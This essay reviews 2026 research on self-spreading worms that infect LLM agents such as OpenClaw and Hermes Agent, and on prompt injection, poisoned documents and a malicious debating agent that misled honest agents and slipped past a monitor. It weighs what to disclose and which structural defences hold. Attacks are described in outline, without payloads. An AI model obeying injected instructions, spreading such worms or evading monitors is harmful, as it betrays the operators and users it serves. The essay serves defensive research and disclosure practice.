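Two recent papers describe worms, attacks that copy themselves from one victim to the next, but only one names the software attacked. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) infected copies of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline intruder had installed on other people's machines. They reported the flaws to OpenClaw's developers before naming it in the paper. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) attacked three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C. They told all the maintainers before releasing the paper.

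*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a third worm, an AI agent that attacks ordinary computers rather than other AI agents. It works out a separate attack for each computer and runs on the computing power it steals. (The first author is Jonas Guan of the University of Toronto, not the Aonan Guan who reported the GitHub flaws.) The prototype uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and took about five days to reach half of an isolated test network.

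The other four teams did not attack live services. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted false documents among the sources of agents that research a question and write a report. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a malicious member of a group of debating agents. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied agents that send each other a model's internal working memory as well as text. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) hid an attack in two pieces of text that look harmless until the same agent receives both.

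| Paper | Real AI products named as targets | What the authors say they withhold | When the rest becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes Agent | Key parts of the payload | After OpenClaw's repairs, in a form to be agreed with its developers |
| Zha and Wang | None, three anonymised | Names, versions, entry points, payloads and attack scripts | When mitigations exist, or on an agreed date |
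| Guan and colleagues | None, the targets were ordinary computers | The model, the agent's design and the code | No public release of the code; vetted researchers may be able to request it |
| Pan and colleagues | Three open-source research agents | Finished false documents, and scripts to produce or plant them | No date or condition |
| Ju and colleagues | None | No code | Released with the paper |
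| Brito and Baquero | None | Possibly the script for the strongest attack | Available to reviewers, with public release perhaps in stages |
| Arif and colleagues | None | The trigger words and the text of the hidden template | No date or condition |

The amount of detail researchers withhold doesn't always match the danger. The Toronto team withholds the most, and what it built could clearly do serious damage. But Ju and colleagues release a complete program for training an attacker, while Brito and Baquero hesitate over a script that only someone with deep access to a system could use.

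### Details that reappear elsewhere in the paper

Two of the seven papers disclose more than their ethics sections suggest. In their ethics section, Zhang and colleagues write that they withhold payload components that would make the attack much easier to carry out, and that they will settle the scope of any release with the OpenClaw team. But they write in their introduction that a minimal implementation is already open source. Both statements can be true if the public version lacks the withheld components and the agreement covers only later material. They should have clarified this in the ethics section, because OpenClaw's users need to know what attackers can already download.

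After the worm worked on OpenClaw, the same team adapted it to Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, and their paper explains why that framework's security scanner missed the new version. The paper's disclosure statement mentions a report only to OpenClaw. If the maintainers of Hermes Agent got no notice, they first learned of the gap in their scanner from the published paper.

Pan and colleagues withhold their finished documents and scripts but publish their prompts in an appendix, describing them as abstracted templates. The appendix gives the full wording of the prompts used to generate the false documents, with blanks for the topic and the claim. Anyone can fill in the blanks and produce new false documents with an ordinary language model. The withheld scripts would save an attacker some copying and pasting, and the withheld documents cover 25 questions the researchers chose,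 which an attacker probably doesn't care about. Withholding them therefore protects less than the ethics section implies.

The only missing piece that an attacker would need is the judgement of the person who chose each false story, split it into steps and reviewed the drafts, which a paper can't convey. The published prompts still supply most of the method. Describing only the two-level design in the paper and making the prompts available to reviewers would have supported the same conclusions.

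Authors can catch such mismatches by listing the withheld items and then searching for each one in the whole package, including the appendix, figures, code repository and example outputs. They have to do this before the first upload, because preprint servers usually keep earlier versions available after a revision.

### Whether the stated reasons justify the release

Ju and colleagues state that disclosure to a vendor is "not applicable" because they attacked only groups of agents they had built themselves. Even with no vendor to notify, researchers still have to decide how much detail to publish, because an attack on a design that many products share can work on those products even if nobody has tried it there. In this study, the trained attacker worked, without retraining, on other models, larger groups and new sets of questions.

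The attack is also effective. A malicious agent joined three honest ones in debates about difficult multiple-choice questions and argued for a wrong answer. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, and a language model asked to monitor the debates identified the malicious agent in only 13% of them.

There are two better reasons for releasing this code. First, an attacker needs a place in the group and records of its earlier discussions, and people outside a closed system usually have neither. Second, the code is needed for the proposed defence. The team trained the honest agents on examples of being misled, which brought their accuracy under attack back to 69%, and anyone who wants to train agents this way needs a program that generates the examples.

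However, many operators rent a model they can't retrain, so publication puts them at risk without giving them a defense they can use. Ju and colleagues also didn't retrain their attacker against the defended agents, and the released code would help someone else do so. The release still seems defensible, because a debate among agents that is closed to outsiders is a poor target for most criminals. Releasing similar code for an open network, where anyone can add an agent, would be harder to justify.

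Pan and colleagues also publish a defence alongside their attack, but operators can add theirs without seeing any attack material, such as the false documents. The defence reminds the agent of the original question each time it plans its next step. On ten questions, this cut the contaminated share of the final report from 38.5% to 18.3%, with each type of claim weighted by how much it influences readers. Publishing a defence is therefore a reason to release attack material only when people need that material to build or test the defence.

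Another common reason to publish is that attackers will find the flaws anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's code is public, so a motivated attacker could find the same weaknesses. Guan and colleagues, who expect that criminals and states are already doing similar research, consider it unethical to keep quiet. Both teams use this argument to justify a warning, but not to justify releasing the whole attack.

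The Toronto team also consulted Canadian science, security and defence bodies, and significantly altered the paper before publishing it. Officials may know what attackers are already using, which university researchers rarely do. But the team's public account doesn't include the advice, so readers can't tell whether the officials approved the final text or just received a copy. Some governments collect attack tools for their own use, so an intelligence agency's interest in publication may differ from the public's. A researcher who cites such a consultation should at least state what type of body gave the advice and whether the paper follows it.

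### Naming a product so that its operators can act

The argument for naming OpenClaw is that its operators could act on the finding. OpenClaw's developers counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that a control already built into the software stopped their worm, but none of the public configurations they examined had it switched on. Operators who read this know which product to check and what to change. If the paper had called the product "Framework A", they would have had to guess whether the finding applied to them.

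Zha and Wang were still waiting for maintainers to respond, so it made more sense for them to leave the three frameworks unnamed. They published the class of weakness, their method of analysis, overall results and a defence. Until the frameworks are named, people who run them learn only that some framework like theirs is vulnerable.

Withholding product names also protects less than it seems to when few products fit the description. Careful researchers have to explain how they chose their systems, and each criterion they give shortens the list of candidates. Suppose eight frameworks meet the criteria and three of them are vulnerable. An attacker can try all eight, while an operator of one of them has a three-in-eight chance of being affected and no easy way to find out. Anonymity would protect the vulnerable frameworks better if there were 200 candidates, because the attacker would have many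 more to try.

Other details in the paper, or the repair itself, can also reveal which products were tested. A screenshot may show a distinctive menu, the authors may thank a maintainer in the acknowledgements, or a table may include a feature that only one product has. A maintainer's public fix a week after the preprint appears can identify the product to anyone who watches the code. Before publishing, the authors can ask two colleagues outside the project to guess the systems. If both guess correctly within an hour, the authors should plan as though the names were public and either wait for the fixes or name the products and describe temporary protections.

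Readers who think they recognise an anonymised system can ask the authors or the maintainer privately. Publicly posting a correct guess ends the embargo for everyone, while a wrong guess sends attackers to an unprepared project.

Suppose a flaw affects three of eight multi-agent frameworks. The most useful step is to publish advice that operators of all eight can follow, such as limiting what an agent may do after reading a stranger's message. This advice doesn't reveal which three are affected, and it could also help the other five, which may have related problems that nobody has tested for.

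### Keeping a result checkable

Withholding details makes a result harder to reproduce. This was an especially serious problem for the Toronto worm because Guan and colleagues' central claim is that policymakers have underestimated small open-weight models, but they don't name the model they used. Other scientists can't test how it compares with similar models, or whether the worm's success came mostly from the agent's design. A sceptic who wanted to check the result independently would have to build another worm, which is worse than giving that person supervised access to the existing one.

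Vague figures can make a paper harder to assess while barely hindering attackers. Zha and Wang report that agents obey hostile text more often when it arrives in one part of the model's input than in another. Their table gives the rates only as "High" and "Lower", and they promise the measurements in a later version. Until then, a reviewer can't tell whether the rates are 90% and 20% or 60% and 50%. Because the frameworks are anonymous, exact averages would have helped an attacker little more than the words do.

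Researchers can avoid much of the problem by planning to use a harmless stand-in. Arif and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the compromised agent printed a reserved marker word, so they could measure how often the two hidden pieces of text came together and took effect without causing harm. They published their code with the sensitive wording abstracted, and other researchers should be able to repeat the experiment with their own innocuous wording. In the original tests, optimising where the pieces were placed raised average success from 23–33%, depending on the model, to 60–65%.

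Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in marker doesn't capture every kind of harm. A model that will print a meaningless word on command might still refuse to send someone's files to a stranger, so reviewers who need evidence about a particular harm may have to see a private demonstration.

Brito and Baquero offer the most detailed plan for showing readers which conclusions depend on withheld material. Their index connects each reported result to the files and commands behind it. For any component they can't publish, they promise to state the reason, explain how reviewers can get access where that is permitted, and provide overall results in its place.

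The paper's strongest attack alters the internal memory that one agent passes to another while the visible message still looks normal. It reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 32% to 8%. The attacker must be able to overwrite that memory and needs a copy of the receiving model to calculate the changes. Changes calculated for a different victim did much less damage. Few attackers could use the attack script, so there is less reason to withhold it than a malicious email that anyone can copy. But the script is also of limited use to other researchers, and reviewers can check the main claim without a public release.

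The same project shows why researchers should keep complete private records of the evidence they withhold. Brito and Baquero replayed recorded attacks to test a check that detects whether someone changed the memory in transit. Their older runs had stored descriptions of the memory but not all of its contents, so the replay could verify less than it could have with full recordings.

A team that withholds its payloads can still publish a hash of the files, to prove later that they haven't changed. It can also offer to run other people's defences against the payloads and publish all the scores. Developers can then test a new defence without seeing the payloads, though they have to trust the team to run the test fairly.

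### Who decides on vetted access

Staged release means publishing the general finding first and sharing the withheld details later or only with approved people. The University of Toronto is setting up an approval process for qualified researchers to request Guan and colleagues' code for defensive work. The team hasn't explained who will count as qualified or who will decide.

Authors are a poor choice as the only judges of who receives unpublished details. They know the material best, but they may be reluctant to share it with a competitor or someone who doubts their results. A university committee can keep those interests out of the decision, and it will still exist after the doctoral students have left, but it may favour applicants with university addresses. Adnan Khan and Aonan Guan found serious flaws in widely used agents, and a process that accepts only academics might turn away people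 with the same skills. Applicants could instead qualify by showing previous disclosures, describing the experiment they want to run and naming someone who will be responsible for the files.

Every additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak. As an illustration, if each has a 2% chance of losing or sharing the files, the chance of at least one leak is 33% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 64% with 50. Real recipients' risks would differ, but approval alone can't make a large group safe, so the team should share only what each project needs.

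Letting approved people run experiments on the team's own isolated machines would reduce this risk. They could change the defence, start the attack and collect results without copying the attack code. Such a service costs money and staff time, which may be why researchers more often send files. The expense seems justified for something like the Toronto worm, but probably not for a payload that works on only one outdated model.

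Authors often overlook that peer review also gives people access to sensitive material. When Brito and Baquero make the attack script available to reviewers, they may not know who those reviewers are, since many conferences keep reviewers' identities secret. They also can't check how a reviewer stores the files or whether a student helps with the review. A conference could hold sensitive material on its own server and record who opens it. Otherwise, the reviewers' package should contain the payload only if reviewers can't judge the main claim from logs or a recorded run.

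### Whether AI models can fill the gaps

Withholding a detail gives less protection if attackers can use a model to reconstruct it. The most direct evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who report that their prototype could use newly published vulnerabilities within hours of disclosure. The prototype's model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The safeguards of commercial AI services, such as refusals and account bans, don't apply to a model running on an attacker's own hardware.

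Those results concern ordinary computers with unpatched software, reused passwords and similar mistakes. A public advisory may give more detail than a redacted research paper. Langflow's, for example, included a working exploit. The agent also got feedback when it gained control of a machine, which an attacker emailing a company's agents may not get. Outsiders can't judge how much human guidance was built into the agent because the team withholds its design. The results are therefore a strong warning about product bugs but a weaker one about prompt injection between agents.

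Zha and Wang's analysis program uses only an AI agent framework's source code to trace which stored text can reach the model. It found 31 such entry points in the three frameworks without manual analysis. The paper outlines the program's three stages but withholds its exact settings. A competent programmer, perhaps with a coding model's help, could probably build a cruder version, run it on every popular open-source framework and recover much of what the anonymised tables leave out.

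The same researchers used language models to write payloads that keep working after an agent summarises or rephrases them. Software can therefore now search for both entry points and payloads. An attacker still needs a test copy of the target, which is easy to get for an open-source framework but may be impossible to get for a company's private system.

Zhang and colleagues' original payloads failed every time on Hermes Agent because its scanner blocked them. After the team adapted the attack, it completed the whole cycle in 57% of 60 trials. Copying the published wording would have failed on that framework, but skilled people who understood why the worm worked on OpenClaw were able to adapt it. If a model can do the adapting instead, withholding the original wording protects against fewer attackers.

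None of these experiments gave a model a redacted paper and asked it to restore the missing parts. A researcher can run that test by repeating the earlier check with a capable model in place of the colleague, giving it the redacted draft, the test copy of the system and a fixed budget. A local model is best, because it keeps the draft private and because a refusal from a commercial service wouldn't show that models can't do the task. The result will date quickly, so a model's failure is weak evidence about what models will be able to do several months later.

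The earlier break-even model shows what the result would mean. Half the operators protect themselves after one month, so average harm over a year is 6.5 units if attacks don't increase. Suppose publishing a payload triples the number of attacks, raising harm to 19.5 units. If the paper omits the payload, attacks stay at their old level until someone reconstructs it. In the middle column, everyone who would have copied the payload can then reconstruct it or get a reconstructed copy, so attacks triple. In the last column, only skilled attackers can reconstruct it, and they don't share it, so attacks rise by half.

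| Time until attackers reconstruct the payload | Harm if everyone can use it | Harm if only skilled attackers can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| 1 month | 17.5 | 9.25 |
| 6 months | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Never within the year | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A three-day delay alone prevents about 1% of the harm. If unskilled attackers remain unable to get the payload, withholding it prevents half the harm, even though skilled attackers can reconstruct it in three days. In this example, who can reconstruct the payload matters more than how quickly they do it. AI assistance is worrying because it could let someone with no understanding of the attack reconstruct a payload that used to require a specialist.

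One skilled attacker who posts a reconstructed payload online has the same effect. The last column is realistic only while the people who can reconstruct the payload have reasons not to share it.

Given these figures, if a maintainer can fix the flaw, finishing the fix before publication looks better than publishing early with the important parts left out. While the flaw is private, attackers have no description to give to a model. Once the general finding is public, the withheld details may stay secret for only days. Waiting helps less with a design weakness that nobody can fix soon, but leaving out the payload is still worthwhile as long as it keeps some attackers from exploiting the weakness.

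### When to release the withheld parts

Most of the seven papers set no firm endpoint for withholding details. Zha and Wang come closest, withholding them until there are mitigations or an agreed date arrives. "Mitigations" could mean a complete repair, a partial one or a paragraph in the documentation, so the authors and maintainers should agree in advance on what counts. Zhang and colleagues tie their release to OpenClaw's repairs, which leaves the timing largely to its developers. A fixed deadline would prevent a slow vendor from delaying publication indefinitely.

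Different details need different publication dates. Names and entry points should normally come out when users can install a fix, or at the disclosure deadline, because operators need them to find out whether they were affected. A payload can wait until it no longer works on any supported version. The authors can check this every few months and should publish each result, even if the payload stays private. There may never be a good time to publish a tool that generates new payloads, so vetted access with a yearly review would suit it better.

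Events can also force a change to the schedule. If someone else publishes an equivalent payload, keeping the original secret protects nobody, and releasing it may help defenders compare the two. If attackers start using the flaw, operators immediately need to know the entry point and the traces an attack leaves in their records, but they don't need a program that produces more attacks. The authors should prepare a short notice with this information before publication, while they still have the logs and the test system.

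## Recommending structural defences that hold

Papers about attacks usually end with advice to the people at risk. Advice to block the text the researchers used protects those people only until an attacker rewords it, as Zhang and colleagues did to get past Hermes Agent's scanner. A recommendation should therefore cover the whole class of attack, including texts nobody has written yet that exploit the same weakness.

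A prompt-level defence, which is a written instruction to distrust or ignore certain content, rarely covers a whole class of attacks. A structural defence is more likely to, because it works outside the model, through isolation or limited permissions, and holds whatever an attacker persuades the model to do. In the payment agents example, a prompt-level defence would be an instruction to the second agent never to obey requests in a summary. A structural defence would have the payment system reject any bank account not on the company's supplier list. Even a completely fooled agent then couldn't pay a stranger, though it could still overpay a listed supplier.

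In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers stopped SQL injection by setting the structure of each query before adding the user's input, not by getting better at recognising hostile text. Natural language has no grammar that allows the same fix, so the researchers conclude that the protection has to come from outside the model.

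A defence inside the model can have a low failure rate per attempt and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in a test of coding agents. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Someone attacking by email can easily make a hundred attempts.

### Written warnings against AgentWorm

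Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of defence against AgentWorm, their worm for OpenClaw. The worm works in three stages. The agent first writes the attacker's text into its own standing instructions (persistence), then carries out a harmful task when it restarts (execution), and finally passes the text to other agents (spread). They counted an attack as successful only if all three stages worked.

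The team tested prompt-level defences using warnings that OpenClaw users already write for their agents. The mildest told the agent to be careful with outside content and to ask when in doubt. The second added that content from web pages, emails and other users is data and never instructions. The third also forbade the agent to change its own configuration in response to requests in such content. The team tried each warning against 180 attacks, spread over four models, three delivery routes and three harmful tasks. The rates without a warning come from the main experiment, which included 1,800 attacks on the same models.

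| Warning in the agent's instructions | All routes | Web page | Add-on | Direct message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| General caution | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Outside content is data | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| No configuration changes on request | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The strongest warning probably helped, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded. With 180 trials at each level, the gap between the first two warning levels is too small to mean anything. Attacks through the add-on route succeeded more often against the second level than against the first, but with only 60 trials behind each figure, chance could also explain that difference, so the more elaborate explanation from Zhang and colleagues is unnecessary.

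The warnings failed mostly because the attacker's text ended up in the same file. The model gave both the same authority and tended to follow whichever was more concrete, usually the attacker's numbered steps. Few agents have the strongest warning anyway. The paper reports in one place that fewer than five of 393 public templates for an agent's instructions include such a rule, and in another that none do.

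### A score of zero with the worm still spreading

OpenClaw also has built-in controls that work outside the model. One limits the agent to a short list of read-only commands on its computer, or blocks all commands. Another, the sandbox, runs the agent's tools in an isolated container and discards any changed files when the session ends. The team tested both on the same four models.

| Stage | No controls | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
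|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Execution | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 |
| All three stages | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting commands stopped only the harmful task. Agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, almost as often as with no controls. The overall score fell to zero because an attack had to complete all three stages to count as a success. An operator who read only the last row would therefore think the two controls equally good.

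Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers and describe the zero as misleading. If the operator later relaxed the restriction, the harmful task could run on agents that had been infected for weeks. Even the zero for execution may be unreliable, because the paper introduces one of its three tasks as able to work where the agent can't run commands, but the defence section reports that all three needed a command the restriction blocked. Researchers should report each stage separately, and for a worm the most important number is usually the rate of spread.

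The sandbox's zero result is more trustworthy because, by design, the changed file disappears at the end of the session whatever the model decides. That protects only against worms that need to change a file. Microsoft Research's worm travelled through direct messages alone. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing on one framework, their worm could no longer persist but could still spread. Operators who turn on the sandbox therefore also need to limit what agents may forward.

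The sandbox has a drawback too, because it discards an agent's useful changes to its own instructions along with the harmful ones. The experiment measured only attacks, so operators don't know how much ordinary work the sandbox would disrupt.

### Settings in public configuration files

To find out whether people use these controls, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub in April 2026. After removing duplicates and files their software couldn't parse, they had 82. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. But 51 (62%) had gateway authentication, which checks who may connect to the agent. AgentWorm bypasses this check because it arrives in messages and pages that the agent reads for an authorised user.

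Many of these people had clearly thought about security but protected the wrong point. The 62% figure combines very different files, though. Gateway authentication appeared in 29 of 36 backups of personal configurations but in only two of the 14 files the team classed as active deployments.

Even if the 14 files were a random sample, finding no sandbox among only 14 would be compatible with a true share of up to 23%, at 95% confidence. For all 82 files, the upper limit would be 4.4%. But the files aren't a random sample, and a confidence interval can't correct for that. People who publish their configuration may care less about security than others, and companies with security teams probably keep theirs private. The files also don't show protection outside OpenClaw, such as restoring a clean copy of the agent every night.

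Nobody knows exactly how many agents the sample represents. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet in late March, far more than its developers counted as active in April. The two figures probably measure different things.

A careful author would write that none of 82 public files enabled the sandbox, rather than repeat Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim that "no operator deploys" it. The weaker statement is enough to support a recommendation, because many of the files are templates, and someone who copies one will have the sandbox only if they find the setting themselves.

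Inconvenience may also put operators off using the sandbox. The team found 14 public complaints about a different control, OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One operator reported that a security setting had no effect in the version they were using. Another spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then lowered the security level.

Some advice is impossible to follow because the control it relies on doesn't exist. AgentWorm succeeded most often through add-ons, so a researcher might recommend installing only those with a verified publisher's signature. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), neither OpenClaw nor the two related platforms it examined had such signatures, so the researcher should instead recommend that the maintainers add them.

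### How many agents need protection

Zhang and colleagues also model how the worm would spread through a large population. In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent meets five others and infects each vulnerable one with probability 0.63, the average success rate in their main experiment. An infected agent therefore infects 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 others per cycle at first. Operators clear a fixed share of infections each cycle, but a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

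In this model, cleaning alone doesn't stop the worm. With 5% of infections cleared per cycle, the share of agents infected at any time settles at 95% to 97%, depending on which AI model they run. With half cleared per cycle, it still settles at 37% to 58%.

The paper doesn't calculate how many agents would need protection to stop the spread. The following arithmetic is original to this reference. Suppose a share p of agents has a sandbox that always works, so that an infected agent infects only 3.15 × (1 − p) others per cycle. If operators clear a share c of infections each cycle, the paper's method of converting these rates means that the worm dies out when

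3.15 × (1 − p) < c / (1 − c)

If operators clear half of all infections each cycle, the right-hand side is 1, and about 68% of agents need protection. If they clear 5%, the right-hand side falls to about 0.053, and about 98% of agents need protection. At that rate, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average, and the worm persists if each infected agent infects just one other in that time.

| Agents met per cycle | Half of infections cleared | A quarter cleared | 5% cleared |
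|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 21% | 74% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 47% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that agents meet at random, that protected agents are scattered at random among them, and that every unprotected agent is equally vulnerable. Real spread would probably be slower than in the first row. Zhang and colleagues point out that real channels are busier than their test network and that people may notice a suspicious request. Operators could also manage with less coverage by protecting the best-connected agents first.

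The result also depends on the order of two steps in the calculation. Converting the infection rate to a continuous rate before reducing it, instead of after, lowers the two main figures from 68% to 51% and from 98% to 96%. In either order, nearly all agents need protection if cleaning is rare.

The same model shows how misleading the overall success rate can be. With restricted commands, that rate is zero, so the model would predict no outbreak. With the measured rate of spread, 0.70, each carrier would infect 3.5 others per cycle. Giving every agent the strongest written warning would lower that figure to 1.85 (5 × 0.37), but infections would still grow unless operators cleared about 65% of them each cycle.

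Advice to individual operators is very unlikely to raise adoption from none of 82 files to 98% of all agents. The maintainers could get much closer by turning the sandbox on by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, although existing installations would also need the change. The sandbox protects an agent even when its neighbours are infected, so an operator can use it without waiting for everyone else. Turning it on while cleaning an infected agent makes sense, because the agent could otherwise catch the worm again in the next cycle.

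### Zha and Wang's control on delayed attacks

Removing both read and write permissions isn't practical for an agent that works with files all day. When Zha and Wang disabled messaging on one framework, the worm persisted but couldn't spread. Disabling file writing as well stopped the worm completely, but it also removed most of what people use such an agent for.

Zha and Wang argue that the danger lies in the order of events. Someone's untrusted text is saved to a file, the model later reads the file, and the model then does something risky, perhaps days after the attacker wrote the text. Each step is normal on its own. Their defence, called RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of content:

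- **Core instructions.** The agent can't change them while it is running. An administrator has to install a signed update.
- **Ordinary files.** The software labels a file as untrusted if its text came from outside, or if the agent wrote it after reading such text. The model can't read a labelled file while it is able to take risky actions. A conventional program may still check the file and return a short, fixed result such as an error code.
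- **Memory.** New entries go into a waiting area. They reach the agent's trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format and pass rules about source and expiry, and the model can't approve its own entries.
- **Web pages and incoming messages.** The model may read them, but it then loses the power to send messages, run commands or change permissions until the software resets its context or a separate check clears the text.

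According to the theorem, an attacker's text can't pass from a saved file to a model that later reads it and then to a risky action under this defence, however many agents and files lie in between. The proof covers two routes. The ban on reading labelled files blocks text that comes back through a file. The model can read text that arrives from outside for the first time, but can't then act on it. Passing the text through further files doesn't help the attacker, because everything the model writes after reading it is also labelled untrusted.

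The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The software must control every such reading and every risky action, so a single overlooked tool that can send messages would break the guarantee. Labels must survive restarts and renamed files. The system must know at the start which files are clean. And something other than the model must decide when to remove a label.

The proof assumes that the software refuses risky actions once the model has read untrusted text, but the policy also lets it ask for approval. If a tired employee approves a harmful request, the attacker completes the sequence that the theorem rules out. The guarantee therefore applies only when the software always refuses such actions, and a paper that recommends allowing approvals shouldn't claim it.

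The strict version would be hard to use in practice. In the payment agents example, every summary comes from a stranger's email, so the second agent would lose its power to pay whenever it read one. This would stop it from paying genuine invoices as well as the false one. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked all their attacks and left legitimate work undisturbed. However, they tested it on only one of their three frameworks, give no counts of attacks or tasks, and are withholding measurements of delay until coordinated disclosure ends. The design is a promising recommendation for framework maintainers, but there is nothing yet for an ordinary operator to install.

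### Testing a defence against people who know it

Defences often look better in the paper that proposes them than they do later. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most. Even modest attackers can gain a lot by adapting. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded an average of 21.7% of the time on one small model, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

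These results mostly concern defences that train the model, instruct it or try to detect hostile text. Structural defences should be harder to beat, since an attacker has to do more than persuade the model, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested these on fixed attacks too. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one weak model and one handwritten attack.

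A larger test supports the same conclusion, though for a simpler task. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result may not hold for agents that act, because checking an answer for a secret is much easier than deciding whether an invoice is genuine.

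How well someone builds a structural defence matters as much as choosing one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several programs that check an agent's actions before they take effect. Of 33 working attack variants, a simple checker would have let through 18 and a more careful one 6. A checker that allowed only what the user's current task required would have let through 1. A recommendation to "check the agent's actions" could mean any of these three checkers.

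In tests with two small open models, the strictest checker let through 1.3% of attacks on one and 7.7% on the other. Marking outside text and adding a detector reduced the second model's compliance to zero. The attacks were fixed, so the results don't show that the detector would withstand an attacker who had studied it, but operators can reasonably use both defences.

Splitting work between agents is another common suggestion. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) gave one agent the job of reading email and another the power to send it. They replayed 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent, and only two succeeded against the pair. Some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second try without any defence, because models don't respond identically every time. Cheng and Tsao also didn't test attacks written for the two-agent design.

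When the team tested the full version of the defence, which also forced summaries into a fixed format, the attacker's content still reached the first agent's summary in 63.7% of cases, but the second agent didn't act on it. Recommending a split would add nothing for the payment agents, which already divide the work this way. The false invoice gets through because their second agent trusts the summary.

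Signed messages have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), signatures and a record of each message's origin cut injection between agents from 31% to 2.8% in a six-agent system. Signatures prevent impersonation, but an agent that an attacker has fooled can still sign its messages. The record of origin helps only if the receiving agent has fewer permissions when handling text that originated from an untrusted source.

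### The Frontier Model Forum and AI Now

Large AI developers now give much the same advice through their industry association. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) recommends fixed limits on tools and actions rather than detection alone. These limits are placed outside the agent's reasoning so that no text can override them. Detection still has a role as an extra layer, because fixed limits on their own may make an agent less useful.

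The brief also divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users. It recommends writing security guidance for each group based on what that group controls, which is also good advice for a paper's recommendations.

The Forum discusses a proposal to prevent any agent in high-risk use from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data. In a multi-agent system, the rule has to apply to the whole network, because one agent can pass untrusted content to another. The rule doesn't cover the false invoice, which causes a loss without revealing any private data.

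Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, showed that hostile text in a software project could make agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's code while checking the project for security problems. AI Now believes such flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level" and advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It also opposes letting any agent that reads untrusted data run arbitrary code or reach critical systems.

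The two organisations agree that nobody should rely on the model to protect itself, but they disagree about whether controls around the model are good enough. Neither settles the matter, because the Forum represents companies that sell agents and AI Now's demonstration covers only one type of task. AI Now's position is most convincing when an agent has to read hostile material and run code with real privileges, because restricting either would defeat the purpose of the task. It is less convincing for an agent that can only sort email. Researchers should be willing to recommend removing an agent from a task, since for some systems that is the only defence that clearly holds.

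Both organisations also doubt that human approval is a reliable safeguard. The Forum warns that people may click through requests without reading them, and that a network of agents may produce too many outputs for anyone to review. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who can trigger 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰). This assumes the catch rate stays constant, but a real reviewer would probably become suspicious before the twentieth request, or might by then be approving everything.

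In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues where a human reviewer was the only defence, a fully compromised model got a severe action approved in at least 92.6% of cases. They suggest automatically refusing further requests after a fixed number, which limits how long an attacker can keep trying. The exact percentage means little because the reviewer's behaviour was assumed. But anyone who recommends human approval should also recommend such a limit, and should keep the number of routine requests low enough for people to read them.

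### What a recommendation should state

To decide whether to adopt a recommended defence, operators need to know who has to apply it, what it costs, what it leaves exposed, and how researchers attacked it in testing. The table gives this information for three of the defences above.

| | OpenClaw's sandbox | Zha and Wang's defence | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Operators now, or the maintainers by changing the default | Framework maintainers | Operators |
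| Cost | The agent's changes to its own instructions are lost, with unknown effects on ordinary work | The agent loses risky powers after reading outside text, and delays are unpublished | Staff time for every request |
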